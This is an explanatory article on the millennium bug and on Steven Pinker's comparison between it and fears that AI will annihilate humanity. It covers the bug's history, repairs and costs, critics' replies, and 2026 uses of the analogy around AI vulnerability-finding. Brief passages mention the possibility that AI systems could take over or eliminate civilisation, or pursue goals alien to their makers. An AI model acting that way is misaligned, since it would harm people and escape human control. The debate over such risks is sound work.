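# The comparison between the millennium bug and warnings of AI catastrophe

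## What was the millennium bug, and what happened on 1 January 2000?

The millennium bug, also called Y2K, was a fault in computer systems that stored the year as two digits, as a shortcut, and so could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. During the 1990s governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing it. People disagreed widely about what would happen at midnight on 31 December 1999, but very little happened. People now cite the bug to cast doubt on other warnings or to defend them. In 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker called the fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will annihilate humanity a 21st-century version of the bug, meaning a false alarm. That fear concerns an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

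### Why programmers dropped the century

In the 1960s businesses kept much of their data on punched cards of 80 columns, and computer memory was expensive. Leaving out the "19" saved two characters in every date. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, calls this a sensible decision for its time. Thomas ran Deloitte & Touche's international Y2K service for several years, so he knows the subject well but is not neutral. He also quotes Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, who had written such programs himself and said it never entered his mind that they would last more than a few years.

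Expensive memory was not the only reason programmers used two-digit years, since a four-digit alternative existed early on. According to Time's *The History And The Hype*, the programmer Robert Bemer added a feature to the business language COBOL in the late 1950s that allowed four-digit years, at the request of Mormons who wanted to computerise their genealogies. Other programmers ignored it, and IBM shipped its successful System/360 machines with two-digit dates. *The Origin of the Year 2000 Date Problem* (Kingsford and Dunn, 1999) traces the problem to a habit from outside computing. Western societies already wrote years with two digits, and programmers did the same. That would help explain why two-digit years remained in use after memory became cheaper.

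Official standards then endorsed the two-digit year. According to a timeline in *Time*, the White House ordered the National Bureau of Standards to settle the matter in 1967, and the bureau kept two digits under pressure from the Pentagon. The federal standard that followed, NIST's *FIPS PUB 4, Calendar Date* (1968), covered data exchanged between government agencies. The historian Zachary Loeb reports in *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026) that it set the date as a six-digit code and allowed a four-digit year where the data spanned more than one century.

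The industry's own standard, ANSI X3.30-1971, made four-digit years the norm and two digits an option. This reversed the draft released for comment in January 1970, American National Standards Committee X3's *Representation for Calendar Date for Machine-to-Machine Data Interchange*, which prescribed two digits and reserved four for "certain applications". The two-digit option was still in the National Bureau of Standards' *Representation for Calendar Date and Ordinal Date for Information Interchange* (1988). The government issued a further revision, NIST's *Representation of Calendar Date for Information Interchange*, only in 1998, to support its year 2000 work.

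Bemer usually gets the credit for the first published warnings. The earlier one, *What's the Date?* (Honeywell Computer Journal, 1971), is a short article that mostly argues for writing dates in the order year, month, day. A note on the shortened year advises "extreme caution" in using the option "for mechanical processing", but the article never mentions the year 2000. In July 1970 Bemer had also drafted a directive for his employer, General Electric, to convert the company's date fields to YYMMDD, with a two-digit year, because that form sorts more easily. The draft survives in the same file as the committee's proposal. The 1971 note therefore reads as a warning about the millennium mainly in hindsight. Bemer's 1979 article in *Interface Age* was explicit and, as Loeb quotes it, said that a program without the century digits "may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000".

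People were discussing the problem, but few acted on it. In a January 1985 online discussion titled *Computer bugs in the year 2000*, a programmer pointed to COBOL's two-digit years and to programs whose source code had been lost, and guessed that IBM would start work on the problem around 1995. According to Time's timeline, IBM acknowledged the problem in 1995.

### How the dates went wrong

In 1999, a program that stores only the last two digits of each year correctly calculates the age of someone born in 1950 as 99 − 50 = 49. A year later, it calculates 00 − 50 = −50 instead of 50. The result is off by 100 whenever the earlier date falls in the 1900s and the later one in the 2000s. Similar errors could occur before 2000. Thomas mentions a 104-year-old woman who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds in 1992, because her birth year, 1888, was recorded as "88" and 92 − 88 = 4.

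Two-digit years could break comparisons and sorting as well as subtraction. The University of Pittsburgh's *Year 2000* (1996) explained to university staff that a program comparing two years would treat 00 as less than 96. An expiry check run in 1997 on a credit card valid until 2000 would therefore treat the card as long out of date. Sorting breaks for the same reason. In YYMMDD form, the last day of 1999 is 991231 and the next day is 000101, so the newest record in a file is placed where the oldest should be. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept replaying the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because 99 is greater than 00.

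Leap years caused a separate problem. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, unless it is also divisible by 100, in which case it must be divisible by 400. The year 2000 was therefore a leap year. Programmers who knew the first two rules but not the third treated it as an ordinary year, while those who knew only the first got it right by luck. Other programmers had used 99 as a code for "end of file", or 00 to mark records the program should skip. The internal clocks of many personal computers also did not roll over properly, so a machine switched on in the new century might give the date as 1 April 1980.

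The effect of a bad date depends on the program. Loeb distinguishes three outcomes: the system keeps working normally, since many functions do not depend on the date; it accepts the wrong number and fills its records with errors without warning; or it stops. Hardly anyone could predict which would happen in a given system without examining it.

This was hardest with embedded systems, computers built into other equipment such as pumps, lifts or medical devices. A British government report that Thomas cites put their number at around 7 billion worldwide in 1996. About 5 per cent failed tests of year 2000 compliance, but among the more sophisticated ones the rate was 50 to 80 per cent. A device could fail such a test just by displaying a wrong date, so a failure was not necessarily dangerous. The food company Kraft had to check 832 industrial controllers to find three or four with a fault. About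 one in ten of the controllers used dates at all, and 4 per cent of those were faulty.

### How the repairs worked

Remediation meant finding, repairing, replacing and testing affected systems before they failed. It began with an inventory, which some organisations could not complete. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Thomas addressed 60 IT directors from a single large British group. None was confident that they could rebuild the group's key systems without introducing new errors, because staff had made undocumented changes and then left.

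Engineers could fix a faulty program by expanding every year to four digits. This removed the ambiguity permanently, but they had to change programs and stored data together, and coordinate the change with every other company that exchanged data with them. The cheaper method, windowing, left the data alone and added a rule for guessing the century. With a cut-off between 19 and 20, for example, a program reads 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. In 2000 it correctly calculates the age of our person born in 1950 as 2000 minus 1950, or 50. But it reads a birth year of 1915 as 2015, and when 2020 arrives, it reads the year as 1920. Windowing therefore postponed the fault rather than removing it, and two connected systems with different cut-offs could misread each other's dates. Ambasna-Jones, in *Did software wolves cry BUG in Y2K?*, repeats an estimate that 80 per cent of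 the computers fixed in 1999 were fixed this way.

A less common trick was to shift years by 28, the interval after which the pattern of weekdays and leap years repeats. Smith (2023) calls this encapsulation in *Y2K "Crisis"*. Many firms bought new systems instead, which suppliers encouraged. Customers tended to add new features at the same time, so the projects ran late and some firms cut their testing short.

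Testers mostly set a system's clock forward to the last minutes of 1999 and watched what happened. Chrysler did this with a whole assembly plant in 1997 and found that the security system would not let anyone in or out. Tests could not cover everything, so organisations also planned what staff would do, often by hand, if a system failed.

### What people predicted

Engineers disagreed about how serious the bug was. Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, did more than most to raise the alarm. His 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" argued that the bug could cause massive disruption and a recession. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, wrote in December 1999, after his department had run its own experiments, that many things might break but few of them would matter much, and that the world would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing. He had been more worried in the mid-1990s,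 when he bought a secluded house with a well and a wood-burning stove. He told Ambasna-Jones that the possibility of chaos had played a part in the purchase.

Governments mostly issued conditional warnings. In July 1998 President Clinton said that the problem, "if not addressed", might cause only "a rash of annoyances" but could also affect electric power. In the same speech, he expressed confidence that people could fix it. The International Y2K Cooperation Center, set up under the United Nations in 1999, warned more strongly that industrial controllers affected by the date tended to fail "in a catastrophic manner". Edward Kelley of the Federal Reserve was already cautiously optimistic about the United States by October 1998.

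Newspapers ran stories predicting blackouts, dry taps and vanished bank balances, but *Time* told its readers before 1 January 2000 that most of the dire predictions were unlikely to come true. *Why You Need To Understand Y2K*, in *Invention & Technology*, quotes a guest columnist in the *Washington Post* who dismissed the worry as "completely unwarranted hysteria".

Survivalists and preachers made more extreme predictions. Philip and Harpold, in *'Party Over, Oops, Out of Time'*, describe dozens of titles from Christian publishers that tied the bug to the last days, talk-radio stories of martial law and concentration camps, and churches that sold their members water purifiers and diesel generators. Some radical libertarians looked forward to the fall of governments. Predictions ranged from apocalypse to Anderson's forecast that only a few breakages would matter, so it means little to say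 that "the predictions" failed. The apocalyptic ones plainly did, but Clinton's was about what might happen if nobody repaired the systems, and people did repair them.

### What it cost

Nobody kept a worldwide account of the spending, and the published figures measure different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $34 billion | United States, 1999 only | International Data Corporation, in Thomas |
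| $50–75 billion | World, a forecast made in 1993 | de Jager, in Smith |
| $100 billion | United States, including $8.5 billion of federal spending | US Department of Commerce, in Smith |
| $300–500 billion | World | Thomas, who calls it "not well evidenced" |
| $320–500 billion | World | Philip and Harpold |
| $300–600 billion | World | Ambasna-Jones |
| $500–600 billion | World | Smith |
| Almost $1 trillion | World | Ian Hugo, who wrote Britain's Y2K standards, in Ambasna-Jones |

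Much of the spread comes from scope, since some estimates cover one country or a single year and others cover the world or the whole effort. Some of it comes from bookkeeping. A firm that replaced its accounting system and gained new features could attribute all of the cost to the bug, or only part. Forecasts also misjudged the price of repairs. DCRT (1996), a computing division of the US National Institutes of Health, cited an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that a medium-sized company with 8,000 programs would pay between $3.6 and $4.2 million, or roughly $500 a program. Analysts at the time expected the cost per line of code to rise from a dollar or two to more than four as programmers grew scarce. Thomas reports that automated tools instead brought it down to a few pennies. Bruce McConnell of the International Y2K Cooperation Center doubted that anyone would ever know the true total.

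Pinker gives the cost as $100 billion worldwide. Smith, citing the Department of Commerce, reports the same amount for the United States alone, so most likely an American figure was mistaken for a worldwide one. If the Commerce figure is roughly right, Pinker's total leaves nothing for spending in other countries. The usual worldwide estimates are three to six times higher. A higher total would not weaken his argument, because if the repairs were needless, more money was wasted than he supposed.

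### What happened

On 1 January 2000 essential services kept running almost everywhere, and nothing like the feared collapse followed in January or later. Faults appeared around the world, but most were trivial and quickly fixed, such as wrong dates on websites and absurd late fees at a video shop. A few were serious. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours after a botched repair, and a British laboratory system gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a Down's syndrome test.

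The quiet new year could mean either that the bug was a false alarm, which would not have caused a disaster even if nobody had acted, or that the money spent on fixing it prevented one.

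## What did Steven Pinker claim about the millennium bug and AI?

On 24 February 2018, the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* published an essay by Harvard professor Steven Pinker, adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, in which he argued that the millennium bug was a false alarm. The essay is about threats to civilisation in general and discusses AI in one paragraph. Pinker separates threats that are "figments of cultural and historical pessimism" from genuine ones, which he wants people to treat as problems to solve. He thinks the distinction matters because false alarms are themselves harmful.

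Pinker had made the comparison before, in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), where he wrote that the fear of computers running amok was "closer to the Y2K bug than the Manhattan Project". He did not explain why he thought Y2K was a false alarm, and seems to have assumed that his readers agreed. He gave reasons only about AI, arguing that human-level AI had always been 15 to 25 years away, that progress was slow, and that engineers would build in safeguards as they do with table saws and cars. He did not add an account of Y2K itself until 2018.

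### Pinker's account of Y2K

The account comes in a passage on why people overestimate the chance of disaster. Pinker argues that a probability given for a very rare event only reflects someone's confidence, which vivid examples and bad news raise. He adds that commentators who spread fear look more serious than those who stay calm. He mentions biblical prophets and Frankenstein, then says that scientists and technologists are vulnerable too, and gives Y2K as his example.

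Pinker explains the two-digit year, then lists the disasters people expected at midnight, when programs would take the year to be 1900 and crash. Bank balances would vanish, lifts would stop between floors, incubators would shut off, planes would fall from the sky, nuclear power plants would melt down and missiles would launch themselves.

Pinker attributes these predictions to "tech-savvy authorities", but the only one he names is President Clinton. He quotes Clinton telling Americans that this was not a summer movie where they could close their eyes during the scary part. Clinton was urging people to act, and in that quotation he predicted nothing on Pinker's list. His July 1998 warning was also conditional on nobody fixing the problem. Pinker names no computer scientist who expected missiles to launch. He also quotes the preacher Jerry Falwell, who thought God might use the bug to start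 a religious revival.

Pinker also says that he had once programmed in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, and that he doubted the doomsday stories. He happened to be in New Zealand, which he describes as the first country to reach the new millennium. When nothing happened at midnight, he phoned his family to tell them. A working telephone is weak evidence, because the call would have gone through whether the phone company had repaired its exchanges or had never needed to. New Zealand did not escape entirely, since the radio station that kept replaying the old news was there.

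He then compares the people who did the repairs to the man in an old joke who sells elephant-repellent powder. When a customer objects that there are no elephants for miles around, the man replies that this shows how well the powder works. According to Pinker, the repairers took credit for averting disaster in the same way.

The joke works because we already know that there were no elephants, whereas a quiet new year could mean either that the bug was harmless or that the repairs worked. As evidence that there was no danger, Pinker says that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and "had no problems, either". His case rests mainly on this claim, but he gives no figures and names no country or business in the essay. Even if the claim is true, places that prepared little may have had little to repair.

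The book contains the same account in nearly the same words. Its chapter on existential threats has a much longer discussion of AI, which the essay reduces to a few sentences.

### Did he describe the fault correctly?

Pinker guesses that a program would crash because it divided a number by the difference between the current year and 1900, which would be zero. He adds that nobody ever made clear why a program would do this. His doubt about that mechanism is reasonable, but he introduced the mechanism himself, with the word "presumably".

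The common failures came from subtracting, comparing and sorting dates, not from division. Some happened years before 2000, so they would not have appeared as a crash at midnight. Pinker also says that very few programs both contained the bug and "performed furious arithmetic on the current year". But a program can get someone's age wrong with a single subtraction, and it may keep running afterwards.

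Pinker mentions one fault that he saw himself, a program on his laptop that gave the date as "Jan. 1, 19100". This usually happens when a program counts the years since 1900, reaches 100, and prints "19" in front. Only the display is wrong, because the program still distinguishes 2000 from 1900. The example shows that some date faults were trivial, but it is little evidence about programs that did confuse the two years.

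Pinker's claim that the bug was rare in embedded systems is better supported. Kraft's check of its industrial controllers is consistent with it, although more sophisticated devices failed compliance tests far more often.

Pinker's conclusion could still be right despite his mistake about the mechanism, since the bug could have been harmless for other reasons. But the mistake makes his background as a programmer weaker support for that conclusion, because engineers were mainly trying to fix a different failure from the one he found implausible.

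### The argument in steps

Pinker does not set out his argument formally. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. Technically informed people predicted that Y2K would cause a catastrophe.
2. There was no catastrophe.
3. Many countries and small businesses did not prepare, and they had no problems either.
4. If the danger had been real, the ones that did not prepare would have suffered. (Pinker leaves this unstated.)
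5. So the danger was never serious, and the repairs did not avert a disaster.
6. So technically informed people can believe in a technological apocalypse that is not coming.
7. AI will not set out to destroy us, because intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate unless someone designs it in.
8. AI will not destroy us by accident, because people would test it before handing over control, and an AI that brilliant would not misread its goal so badly.
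9. So AI will not annihilate humanity.
10. So the fear that it will is a 21st-century version of Y2K.

Pinker's claims about AI (steps 7 to 9) do not depend on his claims about the bug (steps 1 to 6). Someone could accept either set and reject the other.

### Is the comparison a label or evidence?

Pinker may have decided on other grounds that AI will not wipe us out, and may be using the millennium bug only as a label for the fear because it is a well-known false alarm. Or he may be using it as evidence that we should trust warnings about AI less, because experts were wrong about Y2K. The difference matters if the repairs did avert a disaster. Pinker would then lose part of his case if he needs Y2K as evidence, but if it is only a label, it would be badly chosen and his arguments about AI would be unaffected.

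When he writes about AI, Pinker mostly uses the millennium bug as a label. Straight after making the comparison, he gives his two reasons for dismissing the danger, both about AI. The adapted excerpt from the chapter, Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, leaves out Y2K completely without weakening the argument. It also includes points missing from the newspaper essay, such as that an AI trying to improve itself would still have to get new microprocessors manufactured, which takes time, energy and materials.

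Pinker's treatment of other threats also suggests that he uses Y2K as a label. He says that Y2K "does not mean that all warnings of potential catastrophes are false alarms". He regards climate change and nuclear war as real and far from solved, and he thinks that better farming, markets and falling birth rates are already reducing the dangers of overpopulation and resource depletion. If the mistake over Y2K counted against expert warnings in general, it would also count against scientists' warnings about climate change, but Pinker judges each threat on its own facts.

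Pinker does use Y2K as evidence for a weaker claim, that people are "vulnerable to techno-apocalyptic delusions". One example can show that people have such delusions, but not how often. To show how often, he would also have to count the warnings that came true and the dangers that experts missed. He had acknowledged in 2015 that experts have both dismissed technologies that soon arrived and predicted others that never did.

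The weaker claim is still relevant to anyone who worries about AI mainly because clever people worry about it. Y2K gives them a reason to look at the arguments instead. But Pinker also appeals to experts. In the Popular Science excerpt, he says that most AI experts are not losing sleep over the risk. By his own account, computer scientists raised the alarm about Y2K, so experts can be badly wrong about their own field. If so, the calm of AI experts in 2018 is also weak evidence.

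Pinker also gives different reasons for safety in the two cases. He says Y2K was harmless even where nobody took precautions, but his argument that AI will not destroy us by accident relies partly on precautions, because he expects people to test it first. He made the point more generally when he told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that people who fear new technologies imagine the worst without anticipating the countermeasures. Applied to Y2K, this resembles the repairers' view that countermeasures prevented the worst. Pinker could answer that engineers test their products anyway, without anyone predicting doom. Even so, an AI disaster prevented by careful testing would not be much like a bug that was harmless all along.

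### What his critics said

Most replies were about AI, not Y2K. Three days after the essay appeared, Elon Musk complained on Twitter that Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow AI, such as the software in a car, and general AI. Morris (2018) reported in *Fortune* that Musk was responding to a podcast in which Pinker had said that Musk would stop building self-driving cars if he were serious about the threat.

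In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentions that Pinker puts the fear of AI alongside Y2K and people with sandwich boards, but he answers only Pinker's arguments about AI. He thinks those arguments conflict, because if intelligence is separate from motivation, as Pinker says, a very intelligent system could pursue a goal that looks insane to us. Aaronson is not an alarmist about AI and expects more ordinary threats to arrive sooner. Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, also objects to Pinker's claims about AI but does not discuss his account of the bug.

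The main exception is Phil (now Émile) Torres, who writes about existential risk and went through part of the chapter almost sentence by sentence. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres reprints the passage on Y2K and checks it against the source cited in its footnote, a 407-word *New York Times* article that came with a video by Retro Report, which makes short documentaries about old news stories. According to Torres, much of Pinker's account closely follows the article and video, including the quotations from Clinton and Falwell, but leaves out their points in favour of the repairs.

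The article says that Y2K was not all a huge goof, because there were legitimate concerns even though a lot was overblown. It also reports Retro Report's conclusion that financial markets reopened quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly because of lessons from the Y2K work. In the video, John Koskinen, who led Clinton's Y2K council, says that people never grasped how much work had gone into fixing the problem and so concluded that it must have been a hoax. The narrator says that the US Senate's final report found that government and industry had averted a crisis, though they may have overspent by 30 per cent.

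Torres makes a good case that Pinker used his source selectively, but this does not establish that the repairs were necessary. Koskinen was defending his own work, and a sentence from the Senate's report is quoted without its evidence, so readers cannot tell how the senators knew. Torres accepts that people still disagree about how much of the work was needed. Torres also does not answer the claim that Pinker's conclusion most depends on, which is that the unprepared had no problems.

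The video says that most embedded chips did not need fixing, and one of Torres's smaller objections is that this does not mean "very few" did. That is correct, but Kraft's figures suggest that Pinker was roughly right. Another, stronger objection is that Pinker moves back and forth between religious prophecies and scientists' warnings. People had very different grounds for the two, and Falwell's hopes for a revival are not evidence about whether the engineers were right.

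Torres's quotations also suggest that Pinker's $100 billion is an American total, not a worldwide one. The American article says "we spent" that amount, and the video gives the same figure when describing the Senate's findings.

### Pinker's reply and later use of the comparison

Torres published a shorter version of the critique in the online magazine *Salon* in January 2019. Pinker replied that month in an email, which he allowed a colleague to make public. He said Torres had not answered his arguments about AI and had only appealed to the authority of people who agreed with Torres. He also defended his use of quotations and questioned Torres's motives, but he did not mention Y2K.

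He also did not defend his account of the bug in *Enlightenment Wars*, a long reply to critics of the book a year after it came out. There he calls the idea of a general AI that displaces humans a science-fiction fantasy and argues that the AI of the time had a very shallow understanding of what it processed. The bug appears only in the attached list of reviews, in the headline of a CNBC article from February 2018. By then other outlets had also picked up the comparison. The headline of *Harvard psychologist*, in Becker's Hospital Review, called AI fear-mongering "the Y2K of the 21st century".

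Y2K also appears in the introduction to Pinker's later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. The introduction, which describes Pinker in the third person, includes the bug in a list of scares from Pandora to nanotechnology. In the essay, Pinker repeats his 2018 arguments about AI almost word for word, and the failed predictions he cites are those associated with the years 1984 and 2001.

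Pinker does not seem to have made the comparison again after 2018. But he has talked about AI many times since, for example with the AI researcher Stuart Russell on a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2020, so he may have repeated it in an interview.

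## Who else has compared AI to the millennium bug, and to argue what?

Some writers compare AI to the millennium bug to dismiss warnings, as Pinker did, while others do so to argue that warnings deserve a large, organised response. Which argument they make depends largely on what they think the Y2K repairs achieved. A writer's position is not always obvious. In November 2026 Kenneth Smith (2026) published a column called *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, with the summary "The nation needs to modernize, but safely". A reader could take the title as a dismissal and the summary as a call to get on with the work.

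### As proof that alarms about technology are unreliable

Peter Huber of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, drew a general rule from the bug in *The Bug That Didn't Bark*, just after the quiet new year of 2000 and long before the present debate about AI. His "anchorman law of technological catastrophe" was that if a television newsreader can see a disaster coming, it isn't coming. He applied it to things including nuclear reactors, jumbo jets, heart valves and genetically altered strawberries.

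Huber argued that if a problem is real and simple enough for a newsreader to explain in two minutes, thousands of engineers can fix it. Engineers also plan further ahead than broadcasters, and companies that stand to lose money will pay for repairs. By the time the evening news covers the danger, "the fix is already in, if one is needed at all". Accidents still happen, in his view, but newsreaders describe them correctly only afterwards.

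This sounds like Pinker's view, but Huber conceded that old code with two-digit dates "really did have to be fixed", and added that it was. He thought people deal with well-known dangers in time, whereas Pinker thought there had been little danger to deal with. If Huber is right, engineers should keep making repairs. His law also gives no reason to expect that people will deal in time with a danger that engineers do not know how to fix, or that companies can profit from ignoring.

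The history of the bug only partly fits his law. IBM did not acknowledge the problem until two years after de Jager's alarming article, so public alarm may have helped start the repairs. The law also covers only journalists' warnings, not engineers'. Huber's example of something newsreaders explain only after it fails is the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers at the company that built the shuttle's boosters had argued against the launch the night before. Some warnings about AI also come from people who helped build it.

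Huber did credit those who warned about Y2K with a story specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike pundits who keep their dates distant and their details vague. In *AI Is Driving Many Crazy*, the statistician William Briggs complains that warnings about AI are similarly vague. When he pins down a specific reason for panic, he writes, people drop it and offer another. He compares the arguments he received to Y2K "infected by covid". If AI warnings are vaguer than the Y2K predictions, that is a fair complaint, but it does not show that they are false, and it means no date has passed that could refute them as 1 January 2000 refuted the apocalyptic Y2K predictions.

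Briggs argues against AI doom on the grounds that AI is only a set of computer models, that people can unplug them, and that the resulting outages would be temporary. He notes that the SWIFT system for international bank transfers went down for some time in 2024 and that people coped. His case does not really depend on the comparison with Y2K.

Other writers concentrate on who profits from fear. Dave Price, who edits a newspaper in Silicon Valley, recalled in 2023 that Y2K "fearmongering" had helped the local industry sell computers and software at a record rate. In *Hype about AI is overblown*, he also claims, wrongly, that nobody really knew whether the bug existed because you could not look inside a computer and see it. Programmers could read the code, and testers could set the clock forward, as Chrysler did. Price then cites the Segway scooter, which sold badly after an investor said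 it would be bigger than the internet. So he is mainly criticizing exaggeration of AI's importance, and he concedes that AI could "turn us into slaves or kill us".

The progressive commentator Egberto Willies makes a similar argument but accepts that the bug was real. *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids* (Willies, 2026) argues that commercial interests inflated fear of the bug and are now doing the same with AI. Willies says executives use the fear of losing jobs or falling behind to justify investment, layoffs and deregulation. He also mentions Federal Reserve research that found Y2K spending probably did not cause the wider technology boom and bust. That limits how much of the period's spending he can blame on fear of the bug.

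A company selling repairs benefits from fear whether or not the danger is real, so we can't judge the danger by its profits. Those profits are a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell.

### As a contrast with a real danger

In late 2023 Peggy Noonan, a columnist for the *Wall Street Journal*, used Y2K to argue for more worry about AI. *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It’s Real* starts from an acquaintance's theory that the 21st century has been "a reverse Y2K". Computers didn't cause the havoc people expected at midnight, but in her view they did over the next two decades, through algorithms that divided people and kept children hooked. She says few people resisted because 2000 had turned out all right and they assumed this probably would too. She thinks people are now accepting AI just as passively.

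Noonan uses Y2K only to explain why people are complacent, and takes her reasons for fearing AI from elsewhere. She cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who left Google in 2023 and warned that AI systems might take over human civilisation or eliminate it. She also distrusts the people in charge, noting that OpenAI had just fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and rehired him within days. Her explanation for the complacency is plausible, but she gives no evidence that people accepted social media because the new year in 2000 passed quietly, rather than because they enjoyed using it.

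Her title implies that Y2K was not real, yet she writes that remedies "may have saved the day". If they did, the danger was real in both cases, and her contrast between Y2K and AI fails. But her advice to concentrate on AI as people once did on the bug would then be stronger, because concentrating on the bug would have worked.

### As a response to copy

In 2026 some security specialists began to treat Y2K as an example to follow. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use to crash or break into a system. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company's researchers had used it to find thousands of vulnerabilities they rated high or critical in severity. Many were ten or twenty years old. Software maintainers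 had by then fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities found. Anthropic gave the model first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could start repairs before attackers had anything similar.

The next day Rich Mogull, chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argued on its blog that this was "a Y2K-level moment". Mogull (2026) draws the comparison in *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here* because people handled Y2K as a problem of the whole system, with a hard deadline and national resources. He wanted countries to protect critical infrastructure in the same coordinated way, rather than leave every organisation to fend for itself, and to get better at distributing repairs.

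Both problems involve old software with many faults that nobody has noticed. Carlini and colleagues describe one in the video software FFmpeg that resembles a date fault. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and records which slice each part of the picture belongs to, in a field that holds numbers up to 65,535. Programmers also used 65,535 to mean "no slice". This was harmless for years because ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame. But an attacker can make a frame with so many slices that one of them is number 65,535, and FFmpeg then treats empty space as part of the picture and crashes. Programs that used 99 to mean "end of file" had the same weakness, since 99 would one day be a real year. Unlike the date fault, which the calendar would have triggered by itself, the video fault needs an attacker to trigger it.

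The second similarity is that flaws take longer to repair than to find. Mogull distinguishes fixing the code from fixing the problem, because even after a supplier corrects a program, many organisations cannot install the new version quickly or do not know which programs they run. He therefore puts making an inventory first, as Y2K teams did. Similarly, *The 'Mythos Moment'* (2026), by a security researcher who blogs as prof serious, argues that the main constraint in cybersecurity is shifting from finding flaws to repairing them.

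Repair may be faster than the 1 per cent figure suggests. Anthropic had been searching with Mythos Preview for only about a month, and had people check the most serious flaws before reporting them. For comparison, prof serious mentions AISLE, a start-up that had reported about 180 independently confirmed vulnerabilities since early 2025, most of them repaired by May 2026. AI can also help with the repairs. In a US government competition that ended in August 2025, AI systems found most of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched most of those. Automated tools had likewise made Y2K repairs much cheaper than analysts expected. But such tools do not solve Mogull's problem of getting the corrected software installed.

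By the autumn some companies were making large-scale repairs. Bank of America took on 1,000 temporary consultants, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*. The economics writer James Pethokoukis compared these repairs to the Y2K effort in the title of a column, *Corporate America’s AI Defense Is Starting to Borrow from the 1990s Y2K Effort* (2026). *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed worldwide that year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. It also mentions outages that month at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies, which suggested that hurried repairs were breaking things, as the Pentagon's botched Y2K repair had.

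Governments also became involved, though more calmly than Mogull. In December the US government said it was bringing together AI developers, cloud companies, chipmakers and operators of critical infrastructure to strengthen their systems. Blaze Media's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) quotes the government's assurance that advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Clinton had similarly combined urgency and reassurance in 1998.

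The number of flaws overstates the danger, as it did with embedded systems in the 1990s. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in Barack Obama's White House, said that attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of vulnerabilities, and he did not expect the share to rise. Mint's *PHP cyber glitch* also reports his warning that many flaws flagged by AI are false positives, or are in software never exposed to the internet. In Anthropic's own checks, which were more favourable, outside experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of the 198 reports they reviewed. Still, if the share exploited stays the same while the total doubles, attackers will exploit about twice as many flaws. Daniel also said that attackers once needed months to turn a newly published flaw into a usable tool, and now need hours or days.

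Mogull credits part of the success over Y2K to its deadline, but there is no deadline this time. Jonathan Blessing, who coordinated the BBC's Y2K work in the Americas, makes this the main point of *Every Day is Y2K*. Y2K teams prepared for a single night, after which they could stop. Blessing writes that AI of this kind "does not offer a date. It offers a condition", because each new model will find more flaws. Daniel is more hopeful. He compares the large number of flaws being found to a forest fire that clears out old software, and expects developers to be using AI to check new programs before release within two or three years. The work could then shrink even without a deadline, but if Blessing is right, organisations would need to keep making quick repairs indefinitely, and a single national effort like the one for Y2K would not be enough.

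Mogull and Blessing fear that people will use AI to attack computer systems, but they do not argue that AI will wipe out humanity. Neither successful repairs nor a wave of cyberattacks would show whether the fear of extinction was justified.

### As a lesson about dependence

The historian Loeb also writes, in an essay of May 2026, that Y2K cannot reveal whether AI will end the world. He calls Y2K a challenge "successfully met", but thinks it showed how far society had come to depend on computers without noticing. He suggests that talk of doomsday may distract people from less dramatic dangers like this dependence.

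Loeb's evidence comes from how American officials described the bug. At the first House hearing, in 1996, witnesses called it an infrastructure issue that could affect utilities, telecommunications and finance. In 1997, a presidential commission on critical infrastructure cited it as an example of how relying on computers creates vulnerability, and the first hearing of the Senate's special committee on Y2K was about utilities and the power grid. Even people who never used a computer depended on those who had chosen two-digit years. Bemer anticipated this dependence in 1974, when he wrote that "we are at the mercy of a system that must be fully operational".

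Loeb thinks AI is now entering the same systems, including those in finance, telecommunications, and oil and gas, again in the name of efficiency. People who refuse to use AI may still come to depend on it, and on decisions its developers make now. He asks which of today's seemingly harmless technical standards could cause trouble in thirty years, as the date standards did.

He does not name any such standard or describe a failure that dependence on AI has already caused, so his essay suggests what to look for but does not show that it exists. He also does not show that worrying about extinction distracts people from infrastructure. The two concerns may even be connected, because Briggs's remedy for a dangerous AI is to unplug it, which becomes harder and more disruptive as power companies and banks come to rely on it.

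### What each comparison assumes about the bug

| Writer | Was Y2K a false alarm? | What the writer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker | Yes | The fear that AI will annihilate humanity is another false alarm |
| Price | Yes | People should distrust media excitement about AI |
| Briggs | Implies that it was | AI doom is one more panic |
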